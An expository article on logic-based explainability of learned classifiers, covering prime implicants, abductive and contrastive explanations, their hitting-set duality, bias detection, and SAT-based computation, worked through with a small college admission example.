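# Explaining and verifying learned classifiers with propositional logic

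## What does it mean to read a classifier as a propositional formula?

A classifier is a function that takes a description of something, such as a loan application or a medical scan, and returns one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers in use today are learned. A training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, or grows a set of decision trees, until the outputs fit labelled examples, and nobody writes down the resulting rule.

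Propositional logic deals with statements that are either true or false, and with combinations of them formed using "not", "and" and "or". If every feature (input variable) of a classifier is true or false and there are two classes, the classifier computes a Boolean function. Some propositional formula then describes that function on every possible input, whatever type of model the classifier is.

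In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) calls the field that grew from this idea "formal explainability" and traces its recent form to two research teams that started independently. Both wanted an alternative to popular explanation methods that come with no guarantee. In Marques-Silva's example, such a method explains a refused loan in a way that fits an approved loan equally well.

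### A college that admits by formula

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, use a small admission classifier with four features. E is true if the applicant passed the entrance exam, F if this is a first application, G if the applicant has good grades, and W if the applicant has work experience. The college admits exactly those applicants who make this formula true:

E ∧ (¬F ∨ G ∨ W)

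The sign ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "and/or". So an applicant has to pass the exam and have at least one of three other things: an earlier application, good grades or work experience. Darwiche and Hirth compiled the formula from a Bayesian network, a probabilistic model, and it gives the same decision as the network for every applicant.

A *valuation* assigns true or false to every variable. Four variables give 2⁴ = 16 valuations, which together make up the feature space. Susan, one of the applicants in the paper, passed the exam, is applying for the first time, has good grades and has no work experience, so in her valuation E, F and G are true and W is false. These values make the formula true, so her valuation *satisfies* it and the college admits her. (Logicians usually call a satisfying valuation a "model" of the formula, but in this field "model" also means the learned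 system.) Eight of the 16 valuations make E false, and none of them satisfies the formula. Of the other eight, only one fails, the first-time applicant with neither good grades nor work experience. That leaves 7 admitted and 9 rejected.

Some names for the parts of formulas:

- A *literal* is a variable or its negation, such as G or ¬F.
- A *term* is a conjunction of literals that does not contradict itself, such as E ∧ ¬F.
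- A *clause* is a disjunction of literals, such as ¬F ∨ G ∨ W.
- A formula in *conjunctive normal form* (CNF) is a conjunction of clauses. The admission formula already has this form, with E as a clause of one literal.
- A formula in *disjunctive normal form* (DNF) is a disjunction of terms. Multiplied out, the admission formula becomes (E ∧ ¬F) ∨ (E ∧ G) ∨ (E ∧ W).

One formula *entails* another if every valuation that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. For instance, E ∧ G entails E. An *implicant* of a formula is a term that entails it. The term E ∧ ¬F ∧ G is an implicant of the admission formula, because anybody who fits it gets in, with or without work experience. But G is unnecessary, since E ∧ ¬F already guarantees admission. Neither of the remaining literals can be removed, because E alone also covers the one applicant who passed the exam and was rejected, and ¬F alone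 also covers people who failed the exam. An implicant like E ∧ ¬F, which stops being an implicant if it loses any literal, is called a *prime implicant*.

The admission formula has three prime implicants: E ∧ ¬F, E ∧ G and E ∧ W. Its negation, which is true of exactly the nine rejected applicants, has two: ¬E and F ∧ ¬G ∧ ¬W. These five terms matter for explanation because each guarantees a decision and would no longer do so if any of its conditions were removed. Real classifiers are rarely this simple, and a formula can have a very large number of prime implicants.

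One can check an entailment by hand with 16 valuations, but a hundred features give 2¹⁰⁰ valuations, so one needs a *SAT solver*, a program that either finds a valuation satisfying a formula or proves that none exists, as it would for E ∧ ¬E. A SAT solver can also test entailment, because a term entails a formula exactly when no valuation satisfies both the term and the formula's negation. To confirm that E ∧ G guarantees admission, one runs the solver to search for a rejected applicant with E and G both true, and it proves that no such applicant exists.

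Deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is NP-complete, and no known method does it quickly for every formula. Still, Marques-Silva reports that modern solvers routinely decide formulas with millions of variables and tens of millions of clauses. Size is a poor guide to difficulty, though, and the same solvers fail on some quite small formulas.

### Where the formula comes from

The oldest way to read a classifier as a formula starts with the artificial neuron. A threshold unit adds up the weights of its true inputs and outputs true if the sum reaches a threshold. If the inputs a, b and c have weights 2, 1 and 1 and the threshold is 2, the unit outputs true exactly when a is true or b and c are both true, so it computes a ∨ (b ∧ c). Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts based their 1943 paper *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* on this observation. They offered such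 units as an idealised account of nerve cells and showed that networks of them without loops correspond to propositional formulas with a time index. The college's rule also fits in a single unit, with weights of 3 for E, −1 for F, and 1 each for G and W, and a threshold of 3.

A single unit cannot compute some Boolean functions, such as "exactly one of a and b". One hidden layer is always enough, a result that *Bitwise Neural Networks* (2016) credits to McCulloch and Pitts. The crude proof is to store the whole truth table in the network, for example with one hidden unit for each satisfying valuation and an output unit that takes their disjunction. That may take an enormous number of units, so the result shows what networks can express but little about what training will find.

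A neuron can be written as a propositional formula even if its learned weights are not integers. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, give the example of a neuron that outputs 1 when 1.15·A + 0.95·B − 1.05·C is at least 0.52. If C is false, either A or B is enough to reach the threshold. If C is true, both are needed. The formula is therefore (¬C ∧ (A ∨ B)) ∨ (C ∧ A ∧ B), and weights of 1, 1 and −1 with a threshold of 1 would give the same formula. For a whole network, Shi and colleagues turn each neuron into a small Boolean circuit and connect the circuits in the same way as the neurons. This works if the inputs are binary and every neuron has a step activation, meaning that it outputs only 0 or 1. Binarized neural networks, which *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (2021) describes as networks whose weights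 and activations are mostly −1 or 1, also have an exact propositional encoding.

Few networks in ordinary use meet those conditions, partly because the standard training method, gradient descent, needs activations with a nonzero slope. Elser and Lal (2026), in *Learning with Boolean threshold functions*, train without gradients. They treat every node as a Boolean threshold function and search for weights that satisfy all the constraints at once, including one that keeps each weighted sum a minimum distance from zero. With a suitable distance, and if training presents a node with every combination of values on its relevant inputs, the node must be equivalent to one with at most three relevant inputs. Such a node copies a value, takes an AND or an OR, or takes a majority vote of three. On data from random five-layer circuits with 32 input bits and 32 output bits, 256 examples seemed to be enough.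 Accuracy on unseen strings was approaching 100%, while that of a baseline trained by gradient descent did not appear to be. These are synthetic data from circuits that suit the method, so the experiment shows that training can produce a network of logic gates when such a network fits the problem, but not whether one fits most problems.

Decision trees are much easier. In *Logic for Explainable AI*, Darwiche (2023) builds the formula by writing a term for each path from the root to a leaf of the chosen class and joining the terms with "or". A tree for the college might test E, then F, then G, then W. Three of its paths end in admission: E ∧ ¬F, E ∧ F ∧ G, and E ∧ F ∧ ¬G ∧ W. Their disjunction is equivalent to the admission formula, although the second and third paths are longer than any prime implicant because they include tests that the decision did not need. *A Model-Agnostic SAT-based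 Approach for Symbolic Explanation Enumeration* (2022) instead negates each path to a negative leaf and joins the results with "and", which yields the CNF that SAT solvers take as input. For a random forest, in which many trees vote, the same encoding gives each tree a variable for its vote and requires a majority of these variables to be true.

### Probabilities and cut-offs

A probabilistic model also has a formula, though less obviously. To classify an input, it compares a probability with a cut-off, which gives a definite decision. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) calls the resulting function from inputs to decisions the decision function, and works it out for another admission classifier. That classifier uses the same four features as the college's classifier above but computes a different function.

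The admissions classifier is a naive Bayes classifier, which treats the features as independent of one another once the class is fixed, so each feature multiplies the odds of admission by its own factor. The starting probability is 0.30, or odds of about 0.43. For an applicant with everything except work experience (W), the missing experience multiplies the odds by 0.044, the first application (F) by 3.5, the exam (E) by 2.7 and the grades (G) by 8.8. The resulting odds are about 1.57, a probability of 0.61, which is above the cut-off of 0.50, so the applicant is admitted. The same calculation for all 16 valuations admits six, and the formula that is true for exactly those six is (W ∧ G) ∨ (E ∧ F ∧ G) ∨ (E ∧ F ∧ W).

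This function depends on both the cut-off and the learned numbers. Lowering the cut-off to 0.25 admits two more applicants in the table of Shih and colleagues. The formula becomes "at least two of F, G and W", which no longer includes the entrance exam, even though the model's probabilities are unchanged.

Conversely, quite different probabilities can give the same formula. In *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers*, first presented in 2003, Chan and Darwiche (2012) study a classifier that infers pregnancy from a scan, a blood test and a urine test, with a probability cut-off of 0.9. Its formula is S ∨ (B ∧ U), which has the same form as the earlier a ∨ (b ∧ c): a positive scan is enough, and so are positive blood and urine tests together. The model's prior probability of pregnancy is 0.87, but any prior from 0.684 to 0.970 would give the same decisions. Changing the prior alone can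 produce at most 9 of the 256 Boolean functions of three variables.

None of this depends on the naive assumption. *Polynomial Threshold Functions of Bounded Tree-Width* (2025) defines a Boolean function for Bayesian network classifiers whose features also influence each other. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (Darwiche, 2020) makes the general point that classifiers often implement discrete decision functions, even when they are numeric and learned from data. However, the formula keeps only the decision, so it doesn't distinguish an applicant at 0.56 from one at 0.997. Anyone who cares about the classifier's confidence has to go back to the numbers.

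### Features that are not true or false

Blood type has more than two values, and age has many. Binarization is usually used to replace such a feature with several true-or-false ones. For a categorical feature, it creates one variable per value ("type A", "type B" and so on) and adds a constraint that exactly one of them is true. For a numerical feature, it first divides the range into intervals, then treats the intervals as categories.

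Cutting numeric features into intervals loses nothing that affects a decision tree's output, provided the cuts are at the tree's own thresholds. *On Symbolically Encoding the Behavior of Random Forests* (Choi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a tree that compares X only with 2 and 6, and Y only with −7. These thresholds divide X into three intervals and Y into two, so the infinitely many inputs fall into six groups. The tree gives the same output for every input in a group, so a formula over the intervals captures the tree exactly.

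An encoding that works for satisfiability can give the wrong prime implicants, and therefore wrong explanations. Suppose X and Y have three values each and the classifier answers yes if X = x₁ or Y = y₁. Then X = x₁ guarantees a yes. But if we join the "exactly one" constraints to the formula with "and", as is normal when the goal is only to find a satisfying valuation, x₁ no longer implies the resulting formula. A valuation can make y₁ and y₂ both true, although Y cannot have two values at once, and the conjunction is then false even when x₁ is true. Choi and colleagues fix this by making the constraints a premise ("if exactly one value holds for each feature, then yes") and by encoding each value as the exclusion of the others. They prove that this recovers the right prime implicants. Two other encodings they tried miss some prime implicants or return terms that correspond to no condition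 on X.

Binarization can also make a true explanation needlessly narrow. Darwiche's 2023 tutorial has a decision tree over age and body mass index (BMI) that answers yes for people under 18 with a BMI of at least 30, for people from 18 up to 40 with at least 27, and for people of 40 or over with at least 25. For a patient aged 42 with a BMI of 28, an explanation that may mention only the patient's own intervals can do no better than "40 or over, with a BMI from 27 up to 30", which repeats the input. If the explanation may merge intervals, "18 or over, with a BMI of at least 27" also guarantees a yes and is more informative. The exclusion encoding of Choi and colleagues allows such merging, since a term can rule out some intervals and leave the rest open. Darwiche prefers a logic whose variables can take many values over binarization, partly because some random forests cut a single feature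 into thousands of intervals.

For other models, dividing numeric features into intervals is not exact. Suppose a lender approves a loan whenever income exceeds debt. However finely we divide income and debt, some applicants whose values fall in the same intervals will get different answers. We can divide the features before training, so that the model never receives the raw numbers and the formula is exact for a coarser model, or we can keep the numbers and use a more expressive logic.

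Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) extends SAT solving with theories such as arithmetic, so a basic statement can be an inequality such as "income − debt > 0". Mixed integer linear programming looks for values of Boolean, whole-number and real variables that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Either can describe a neural network with the common ReLU activation, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. A Boolean variable records which case holds, and linear constraints relate the output to the input. Marques-Silva notes that entailment and prime implicants generalise to these settings, so the same logical questions can be asked, but the solver must also handle arithmetic.

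### Explaining, checking and replacing

One use of such a formula is to explain a single decision. Suppose Susan asks why she was admitted. The only prime implicant of the admission formula that fits her is E ∧ G, so her exam and grades are enough to admit her, whatever the rest of her application contains.

Another is to check a property of the classifier as a whole, across all 16 valuations. For example, we can check whether good grades ever cause a rejection by using a SAT solver to search for two applicants who differ only in G, where the college admits the one without good grades and rejects the other. No such pair exists. The same search for first-time applicants does find a pair. When both applicants have passed the exam but have neither good grades nor experience, the college admits the repeat applicant and rejects the first-time one.

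The third is to replace the classifier with rules people can read. In the college example, the formula is already such a rule. For a network with hundreds of inputs, an exact formula may be as unreadable as the weights, so people who extract rules from trained networks often settle for a short list of rules that agrees with the network on most inputs. A property proved for the list may then fail for the network on inputs where the two disagree.

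## What counts as a reason for a single decision?

Greg, another applicant in the paper by Darwiche and Hirth, passed the entrance exam (E), has applied before (¬F), has poor grades (¬G) and has work experience (W). He satisfies the admission formula E ∧ (¬F ∨ G ∨ W), so the college admits him. Two combinations of his features are each enough to get him in, whereas Susan had only one, so it is harder to say what "the reason" for his admission is.

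### What guarantees the decision

Write v for the instance, vᵢ for its value on feature i, and κ(x) for the class that the classifier gives to an input x. A set X of features is *sufficient* for the decision on v if

for every x in the feature space: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v).

An *abductive explanation* is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if it loses any feature. Sufficiency is a strong condition because the decision must stay the same for every combination of values of the other features, however odd.

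For Greg, {E, F} is sufficient because, with E true and F false, the college admits him under all four valuations of G and W. The set is also minimal, because with Greg's values it becomes E ∧ ¬F, one of the three prime implicants of the admission formula. His other abductive explanation is {E, W}, which matches the prime implicant E ∧ W. He does not satisfy the third, E ∧ G. In general, the abductive explanations of a positive decision are the prime implicants that the instance satisfies. For a rejection, we use the prime implicants of the negated formula instead.

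Adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient. The college admits all four valuations that share Greg's values for E and F, so it also admits the two that remain when we fix G as well. Of the 16 subsets of Greg's features, six are sufficient, namely those that contain E and at least one of F and W. This property, monotonicity, makes it easy to test whether a sufficient set is minimal. If removing each feature on its own breaks the guarantee, removing several also breaks it, so we don't need to check smaller subsets. Monotonicity can fail if we only require the decision to be probable, as Marques-Silva (2026) notes in *Trustable Explainable AI*. Fixing an extra feature may then single out a group in which the decision is less common.

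Minimal sets for the same decision can differ in size. The other admissions classifier, from Shih and colleagues, has the formula (W ∧ G) ∨ (E ∧ F ∧ G) ∨ (E ∧ F ∧ W). An applicant with all four features has three abductive explanations, one with two features and two with three.

### What would change it

People who ask "why?" often have an alternative in mind, such as why they didn't get the loan. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, give such questions a definition of their own. A set Y of features can change the decision if

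there is some x in the feature space with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ κ(v).

A *contrastive explanation* is a set Y of features such that changing their values can change the decision, but changing only the features in a proper subset of Y cannot. It requires only one x for which the decision changes, whereas an abductive explanation has to hold for every x.

Greg has two contrastive explanations. One is {E}, because the college would reject him if he had failed the exam. The other is {F, W}, because the college would also reject him if he were a first-time applicant without work experience. Either of those two changes alone would leave him admitted. His grades appear in neither set, nor in his abductive explanations.

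A contrastive explanation need not be sensible advice. The only applicant who passed the exam and was still rejected is a first-time applicant with neither good grades nor work experience. The contrastive explanations are {F}, {G} and {W}, so changing any one of these features would reverse the decision. Better grades and work experience take effort, but F changes as soon as the applicant applies again.

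Contrastive explanations can also expose a flaw in a classifier. Ignatiev and colleagues trained an ensemble of 100 decision trees to tell real handwritten digits from digits generated by a neural network. It classified 80% of the test images correctly. For one real image of a 6, they found many pixels that would each flip the decision if changed alone, including some at the edge of the image, away from the digit. The generator tends to leave a few grey pixels at the edges, which real images rarely have, and the classifier had apparently learned to rely on this defect.

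### Each kind determines the other

A *hitting set* for a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them, and it is minimal if removing any member would break this. Greg's abductive explanations are {E, F} and {E, W}. Their minimal hitting sets are {E} and {F, W}, which are his contrastive explanations. The minimal hitting sets of those are {E, F} and {E, W}, his abductive explanations again.

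The abductive explanations of a decision are always the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, meaning the minimal sets that share a feature with every contrastive explanation. A set X of features is sufficient exactly when the features outside X cannot change the decision, which happens exactly when no contrastive explanation lies wholly outside X. So the sufficient sets are those that share a feature with every contrastive explanation. The abductive explanations are the minimal sufficient sets, so they are the minimal hitting sets. The same argument with the roles exchanged shows that the contrastive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the abductive explanations.

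Ignatiev and colleagues derive the result from Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosis and later work on contradictory sets of statements. Greg's four feature values contradict the false statement that the college rejects him. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of his values that produces this contradiction. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of his values whose removal resolves it.

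A feature therefore forms a contrastive explanation by itself exactly when it appears in every abductive explanation, as E does for Greg.

The duality also gives a way to list all explanations of both kinds. Ignatiev and colleagues did this for every instance in six datasets, using ensembles of small decision trees as classifiers. The average number of abductive explanations per instance ranged from 1.8 on a lending dataset to 59.2 on the German credit data. Contrastive explanations were slightly more numerous, averaging 2.0 and 66.8 on the same two datasets, but tended to be smaller. A person given one abductive explanation on the German data therefore sees, on average, one of about 59 equally correct ones, and which one they see may depend only on the order in which a program tried the features.

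### The complete reason and the word "because"

Darwiche and Hirth, who call abductive explanations "sufficient reasons", avoid this choice by joining all of them with "or". The result is the *complete reason* for the decision. Greg's is (E ∧ ¬F) ∨ (E ∧ W), which simplifies to E ∧ (¬F ∨ W). This means that he passed the exam and either has applied before or has work experience. Six of the seven applicants the college admits satisfy this condition. The seventh is Susan, whose complete reason is E ∧ G.

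*On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2021) defines a logical operation that computes the complete reason from a classifier's formula and an instance, without first listing the sufficient reasons. For a formula in CNF, the operation amounts to deleting from each clause the literals that are false of the instance. The admission formula has the clauses E and ¬F ∨ G ∨ W. Greg lacks good grades, so we delete G and get E ∧ (¬F ∨ W). For Susan we delete ¬F and W, which leaves E ∧ G.

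A characteristic of the instance is *necessary* if it appears in every sufficient reason. Changing exactly one necessary characteristic always changes the decision, but changing several at once may not. Darwiche and Hirth give the formula (X ∧ Y ∧ Z) ∨ (¬X ∧ ¬Y ∧ Z) and the instance in which all three variables are true. All three characteristics are necessary, yet flipping both X and Y leaves the decision at yes. When a decision stays the same after necessary characteristics change, none of its original sufficient reasons still holds.

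Darwiche and Hirth allow the statement "the decision was made because τ" only if the term τ is the complete reason, which means that it is the only sufficient reason. For example, they can say that the college admitted Susan because she passed the exam and has good grades. No such statement is true of Greg, because he passed the exam and either his work experience or his earlier application would have been enough alongside it. The definition is therefore stricter than everyday speech, in which many people would say that Greg got in because he passed the exam and has work experience.

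They also define "the decision would stick even if ρ because τ". To check such a statement, we change the instance to make ρ true and see whether τ is the complete reason for the same decision on the changed instance. If we take away Greg's work experience, the college still admits him, and the complete reason shrinks to E ∧ ¬F. So he would get in even if he had no work experience, because he passed the exam and has applied before. If we improve his grades instead, the college still admits him, but the decision now has three sufficient reasons, so we can't add a "because" clause.

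### When a reason reveals bias

Some features, such as gender or ethnicity, should play no part in a decision. Darwiche and Hirth call these *protected*. They define a decision as biased if changing only protected features of the instance could change the decision. A classifier is biased if it makes at least one biased decision.

Their first theorem on the subject is that a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient reason for it contains a protected feature. A reason with no protected features guarantees the decision whatever values those features take. If every reason contains a protected feature, fixing all the unprotected features does not guarantee the decision, so some change to the protected ones must flip it.

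The paper illustrates this with a college that admits people with good grades (G) if they also passed the exam (E), are male (M) or come from a rich hometown (R):

(G ∧ E) ∨ (G ∧ M) ∨ (G ∧ R)

Bob has good grades (G), failed the exam, is male (M) and comes from a rich hometown (R). M and R are protected features. The sufficient reasons for admitting him are G ∧ M and G ∧ R. Both contain a protected feature, so the decision is biased. Changing only M or only R would not change the decision, so a test that varied one protected feature at a time would miss the bias.

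Lisa has good grades, passed the exam, is not male and comes from a rich hometown. Her sufficient reasons are G ∧ E and G ∧ R. The decision to admit her is unbiased because G ∧ E contains no protected feature. But the classifier is biased because G ∧ R contains the protected feature R. By the second theorem, a classifier is biased exactly when at least one of its decisions has a sufficient reason that contains a protected feature. Sufficient reasons are minimal, so G alone cannot guarantee admission, and there must be two possible applicants with good grades who differ only in their hometown and get different decisions. Nancy and Heather are such a pair. Both have good grades, failed the exam and are not male, but the college admits Heather, who comes from a rich hometown, and rejects Nancy, who doesn't. Lisa's case is enough to prove the bias even if neither of them ever applied.

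To apply the test to a single decision, we need all of its sufficient reasons, since one we miss could be the only one without a protected feature. For example, when X, Y and Z are all true, the sufficient reasons for the formula (X ∧ Z) ∨ (Y ∧ ¬Z) being true are X ∧ Z and X ∧ Y. As Darwiche and Hirth point out, some algorithms skip X ∧ Y because the formula can be written without it. If Z were protected, a program that found only X ∧ Z would wrongly report a biased decision.

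The theorems are exact, but they apply only to this definition of bias. A classifier that never receives an applicant's ethnicity could still use the postcode as a stand-in, and it would pass the test unless the postcode was on the protected list.

### Two origins and a dispute about a name

The two teams that started formal explainability arrived at the same definition in different ways. Shih and colleagues began with prime implicants in 2018 and called their explanations PI-explanations. They also proposed minimum-cardinality explanations. For a positive decision, this is a smallest set of positive features that would still produce a yes if all the other features were negative. In their admissions classifier, an applicant with all four features has only one such explanation, which consists of work experience and good grades.

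*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) starts from abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to hypotheses that would account for it. A logical abduction problem has a background theory, observed facts and possible hypotheses. A solution is a set of hypotheses that is consistent with the theory and, together with it, entails the facts. For Greg, the theory is the encoded classifier, the observed fact is his admission, and the hypotheses are his four feature values. Any set of these values is consistent with the theory, because Greg himself satisfies both. A set is therefore a solution if it and the theory entail his admission, which is the definition of a sufficient set.

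This approach led to a more general method because it needs only an encoding of the model and a solver that can test entailment. In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) calls the two views equivalent but prefers abduction because it is easier to extend to features with many values and to models that predict numbers.

Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, object that these explanations misuse the word "abduction", because abduction does not have to start from one particular input. They also make a practical objection: if features are continuous, an explanation that fixes a patient's age and cholesterol at their exact values covers a region with no volume and cannot describe how the two features interact.

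Labbaf and colleagues instead propose *space explanations*. A space explanation is any formula over the features that guarantees the class, so it can include inequalities that relate several features. They compared space explanations with abductive explanations on a small network that predicts heart attack risk from 13 features. Abductive explanations left 38% of the features free on average and had about 8 conditions. Space explanations fixed no feature at its original value, but had 51 inequalities on average. Removing every unnecessary inequality left roughly 4 to 6, but raised the time per patient from 0.04 seconds to between 8 and 17 seconds. On their two larger networks, this simplification did not finish within two hours.

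Marques-Silva replied in 2026 by writing out the abduction problem in full. Each feature has a hypothesis that its value is the same as in the instance, and the fact to explain is that the class stays the same. This fits the standard definition of logic-based abduction, so Marques-Silva is right about the name.

The 2018 paper contains the unrestricted version that Labbaf and colleagues have in mind. In its first formulation for true-or-false features, the hypotheses include both values of every feature, whatever the instance. For the college, the minimal solutions would then be all three prime implicants, including E ∧ G, which is not true of Greg. Restricting the hypotheses to Greg's own values makes the solutions explain how he got in rather than how people get in generally. This restriction is a choice of hypotheses within abduction, and it has the same drawback for continuous features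 whatever one calls it.

### Counterfactuals and prime implicates

The terminology for contrastive explanations is also inconsistent. An *implicate* of a formula is a clause that the formula entails, and it is prime if no shorter part of it is also an implicate. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) shows that contrastive explanations correspond to prime implicates, but Marques-Silva writes that they are not prime implicates.

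Both are right, because Darwiche and Ji mean the prime implicates of the complete reason, while Marques-Silva means those of the classifier. The prime implicates of the admission formula are E and ¬F ∨ G ∨ W. The second includes grades, which play no part in Greg's contrastive explanations. The prime implicates of Greg's complete reason, E ∧ (¬F ∨ W), are E and ¬F ∨ W, which match {E} and {F, W}. Marques-Silva adds that the "there is some x" definition works directly on an encoded model, without first compiling it into another form, which can take a great deal of computation for complex models.

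Darwiche and Ji call these prime implicates "necessary reasons". Darwiche and Hirth had used the same phrase in 2020 for a decision's only sufficient reason. Greg has two necessary reasons under the newer definition but none under the older one.

Some authors call contrastive explanations "counterfactual explanations". A counterfactual explanation usually describes a changed input that would get a different answer, while a contrastive explanation only names the features to change. The difference is slight when features are true or false, since each has only one other value, but it matters more when features have several values. In Darwiche's example, a decision tree classifies Lara, who has diabetes, is overweight and has blood type A, as having a disease. One contrastive explanation is her weight together with her blood type, but only three of the six ways to change both would change the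 answer. For example, the answer would be no if she were underweight with type O, but still yes if she were underweight with type AB. Darwiche describes a more general kind of necessary reason that also states which values to avoid, so that every change it suggests works.

With more than two classes, changing a decision may not produce the one the person wanted. Darwiche considers an applicant who gets a small loan and would like a large one. An ordinary contrastive explanation might describe a change that leads to no loan. To aim for the large loan, we can merge "small loan" and "no loan" into one class and explain why the applicant falls in it. Ignatiev and colleagues call the result a targeted contrastive explanation. Their duality theorem does not cover these explanations if we keep the original classes, because the abductive explanations then guarantee specifically a small loan. In *Why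 this and not that?*, Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) answer "Why P but not Q?" by computing causes for both P and Q and comparing them. Their framework includes a version of the existing contrastive explanations that requires the fewest possible features.

### When the only reason is the whole input

A parity classifier outputs yes when an odd number of its features are true. Changing any one feature changes the output, so a set that omits even one feature is not sufficient for the decision. Every decision therefore has exactly one abductive explanation, the entire input. With 100 features, that explanation has 100 literals. There are also 100 contrastive explanations, each a single feature and none more informative than another. Darwiche and Marquis use a related two-variable formula, "x and y have the same value", as an example of one whose truth can depend on any single variable.

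The abductive explanation is correct, since every feature of the input matters, but it is useless to a reader. The rule is short and only checks whether the number of true features is odd. An abductive explanation cannot express that rule because it can only list values that the instance has. The complete reason doesn't help either, because there is only one sufficient reason and so it is the same list of 100 literals.

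We could drop the restriction and accept any formula that is true of the instance and guarantees the decision. Darwiche points out that the weakest such formula is always the one for the whole class, so every instance in the class would receive the same explanation. Labbaf and colleagues accept a formula for the whole class as one possible space explanation. That formula is the short rule for the parity classifier, but for a large neural network it would be the whole network written out as logic.

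## How are reasons computed, and for which classifiers is that feasible?

Greg's explanations were easy to find by hand because the college's classifier has only four features and a one-line formula. Larger classifiers need a program, and there are two main approaches. One runs a solver each time someone wants a decision explained. The other, knowledge compilation, rewrites the whole classifier once into a form that makes later questions quick to answer, though the rewriting often takes a great deal of computation.

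### Dropping one feature at a time

We give the solver the classifier as a set of constraints, such as the CNF of a random forest or the linear constraints of a ReLU network. We add Greg's four feature values and the false statement that the college rejects him. These constraints have no solution, because the college admits him. We then leave out one of his values and run the solver again. If there is still no solution, the remaining values guarantee admission, and we drop that value permanently. If there is a solution, it describes a rejected applicant who shares the remaining values, so we put the value back.

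In the order E, F, G, W, the run goes as follows:

1. Without E, the solver finds a rejected applicant who failed the exam but otherwise matches Greg. E stays.
2. Without F, there is no solution. F goes.
3. Without G, there is still no solution, since E and W are enough. G goes.
4. Without W, only E is left, and the solver finds the first-time applicant who passed the exam but has neither good grades nor experience. W stays.

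The result is {E, W}. Reversing the order removes W and G and leaves {E, F}, or E ∧ ¬F as a term. Both results are correct, and which one Greg gets depends only on the order.

One pass is enough because removing more features from an insufficient set can't make it sufficient. An instance with m features therefore takes m runs of the solver.

A similar pass finds a contrastive explanation. We start with every feature free to change and go through them one at a time, fixing each one only if a rejection remains possible. For Greg, we can fix E, because changing F and W is enough to get him rejected. F must then stay free, G can be fixed, and W must stay free, so the result is {F, W}.

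SAT researchers already had algorithms for this kind of problem. In their terms, the encoded classifier and the statement of rejection are *hard* constraints, which must hold, and Greg's values are *soft* constraints, which can be dropped. Abductive explanations are *minimal unsatisfiable subsets*, which produce the contradiction, and contrastive explanations are *minimal correction subsets*, whose removal resolves it. Marques-Silva points out that existing programs for extracting and listing such subsets can therefore be used on classifiers. The guarantee depends on the explaining program being correct, and Marques-Silva cites work that found bugs in publicly available ones.

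### Finding the smallest explanation

Deletion finds a set from which nothing can be removed, but a different set may be smaller. In their paper on abduction, Ignatiev and colleagues find a smallest one by using the hitting-set duality between the two kinds of explanation. The algorithm keeps a list of sets of features, each of which must share at least one feature with every sufficient set. It repeatedly proposes a smallest hitting set for the list and tests whether that set is sufficient. If it isn't, the solver returns a counterexample, and the features on which it differs from the instance form a new set for the list.

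For Greg, the list starts empty, so the algorithm first proposes the empty set, which fails because not everyone gets in. Suppose the counterexample is an applicant who differs from Greg only in having failed the exam. The list now contains {E}, so the next proposal is {E}. This fails too, and the counterexample is the first-time applicant with neither good grades nor experience, who differs from Greg in F and W, so {F, W} is added to the list. The smallest sets that hit both {E} and {F, W} have two members. The algorithm proposes one of them, say {E, F}, which is sufficient, and stops.

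No smaller set is sufficient. A set that contains neither F nor W, for example, fixes only values that Greg shares with the second counterexample, whom the college rejects. Every sufficient set must therefore contain at least one element of each set on the list, and the proposal was a smallest set that does.

The number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of features, and each round includes a search for a smallest hitting set, which is itself NP-hard. A SAT solver can check in one run whether a given set is sufficient, meaning that every input with those values gets the same decision. To decide whether some set of at most k features is sufficient, we also have to search for a set that passes this check. Problems with this "there is ... such that for all ..." form belong to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂ᵖ. Finding a smallest explanation is among the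 hardest of them in general, so the search over sets would remain hard even if each SAT run were instant.

### The first experiments

Ignatiev and colleagues tested both algorithms on neural networks with a single hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 neurons. They used 12 datasets with 9 to 32 features and ran everything on a laptop. With a mixed integer linear programming solver, computing an abductive explanation took between 0.06 and 0.85 seconds on average, depending on the dataset.

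The explanations were long, containing 60.5% of the features on average, from 28.5% on a dataset of US Congress votes to 86.7% on a dataset of glass samples. On nine of the 12 datasets, the explanation of at least one instance contained every feature.

Searching for the smallest explanations brought little benefit for the extra time it took. On three datasets the program couldn't explain all the instances within its half-hour limit. On the other nine, the average length fell from about 58% of the features to 53%, while the time rose, on a hepatitis dataset from 0.06 to 2.89 seconds. Most later work settles for sets that are minimal, meaning no feature can be dropped, but not necessarily the smallest.

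Images were much harder. For networks that distinguish two handwritten digits, such as 1 and 3, computing one explanation took 53 seconds on average, and the explanation contained about 64% of the 784 pixels. The program found no smallest explanation within an hour. The explanations also depended on the order in which the program tried to remove pixels. When it went from the top left corner to the bottom right, it removed the top of the image and kept the bottom. Ignatiev and colleagues call this explanation correct from a logical perspective but admit that it may not satisfy some users, since it gives no reasonable hint of why the image got its label. Starting with pixels far from the centre, or with dark pixels, gave different but equally correct explanations.

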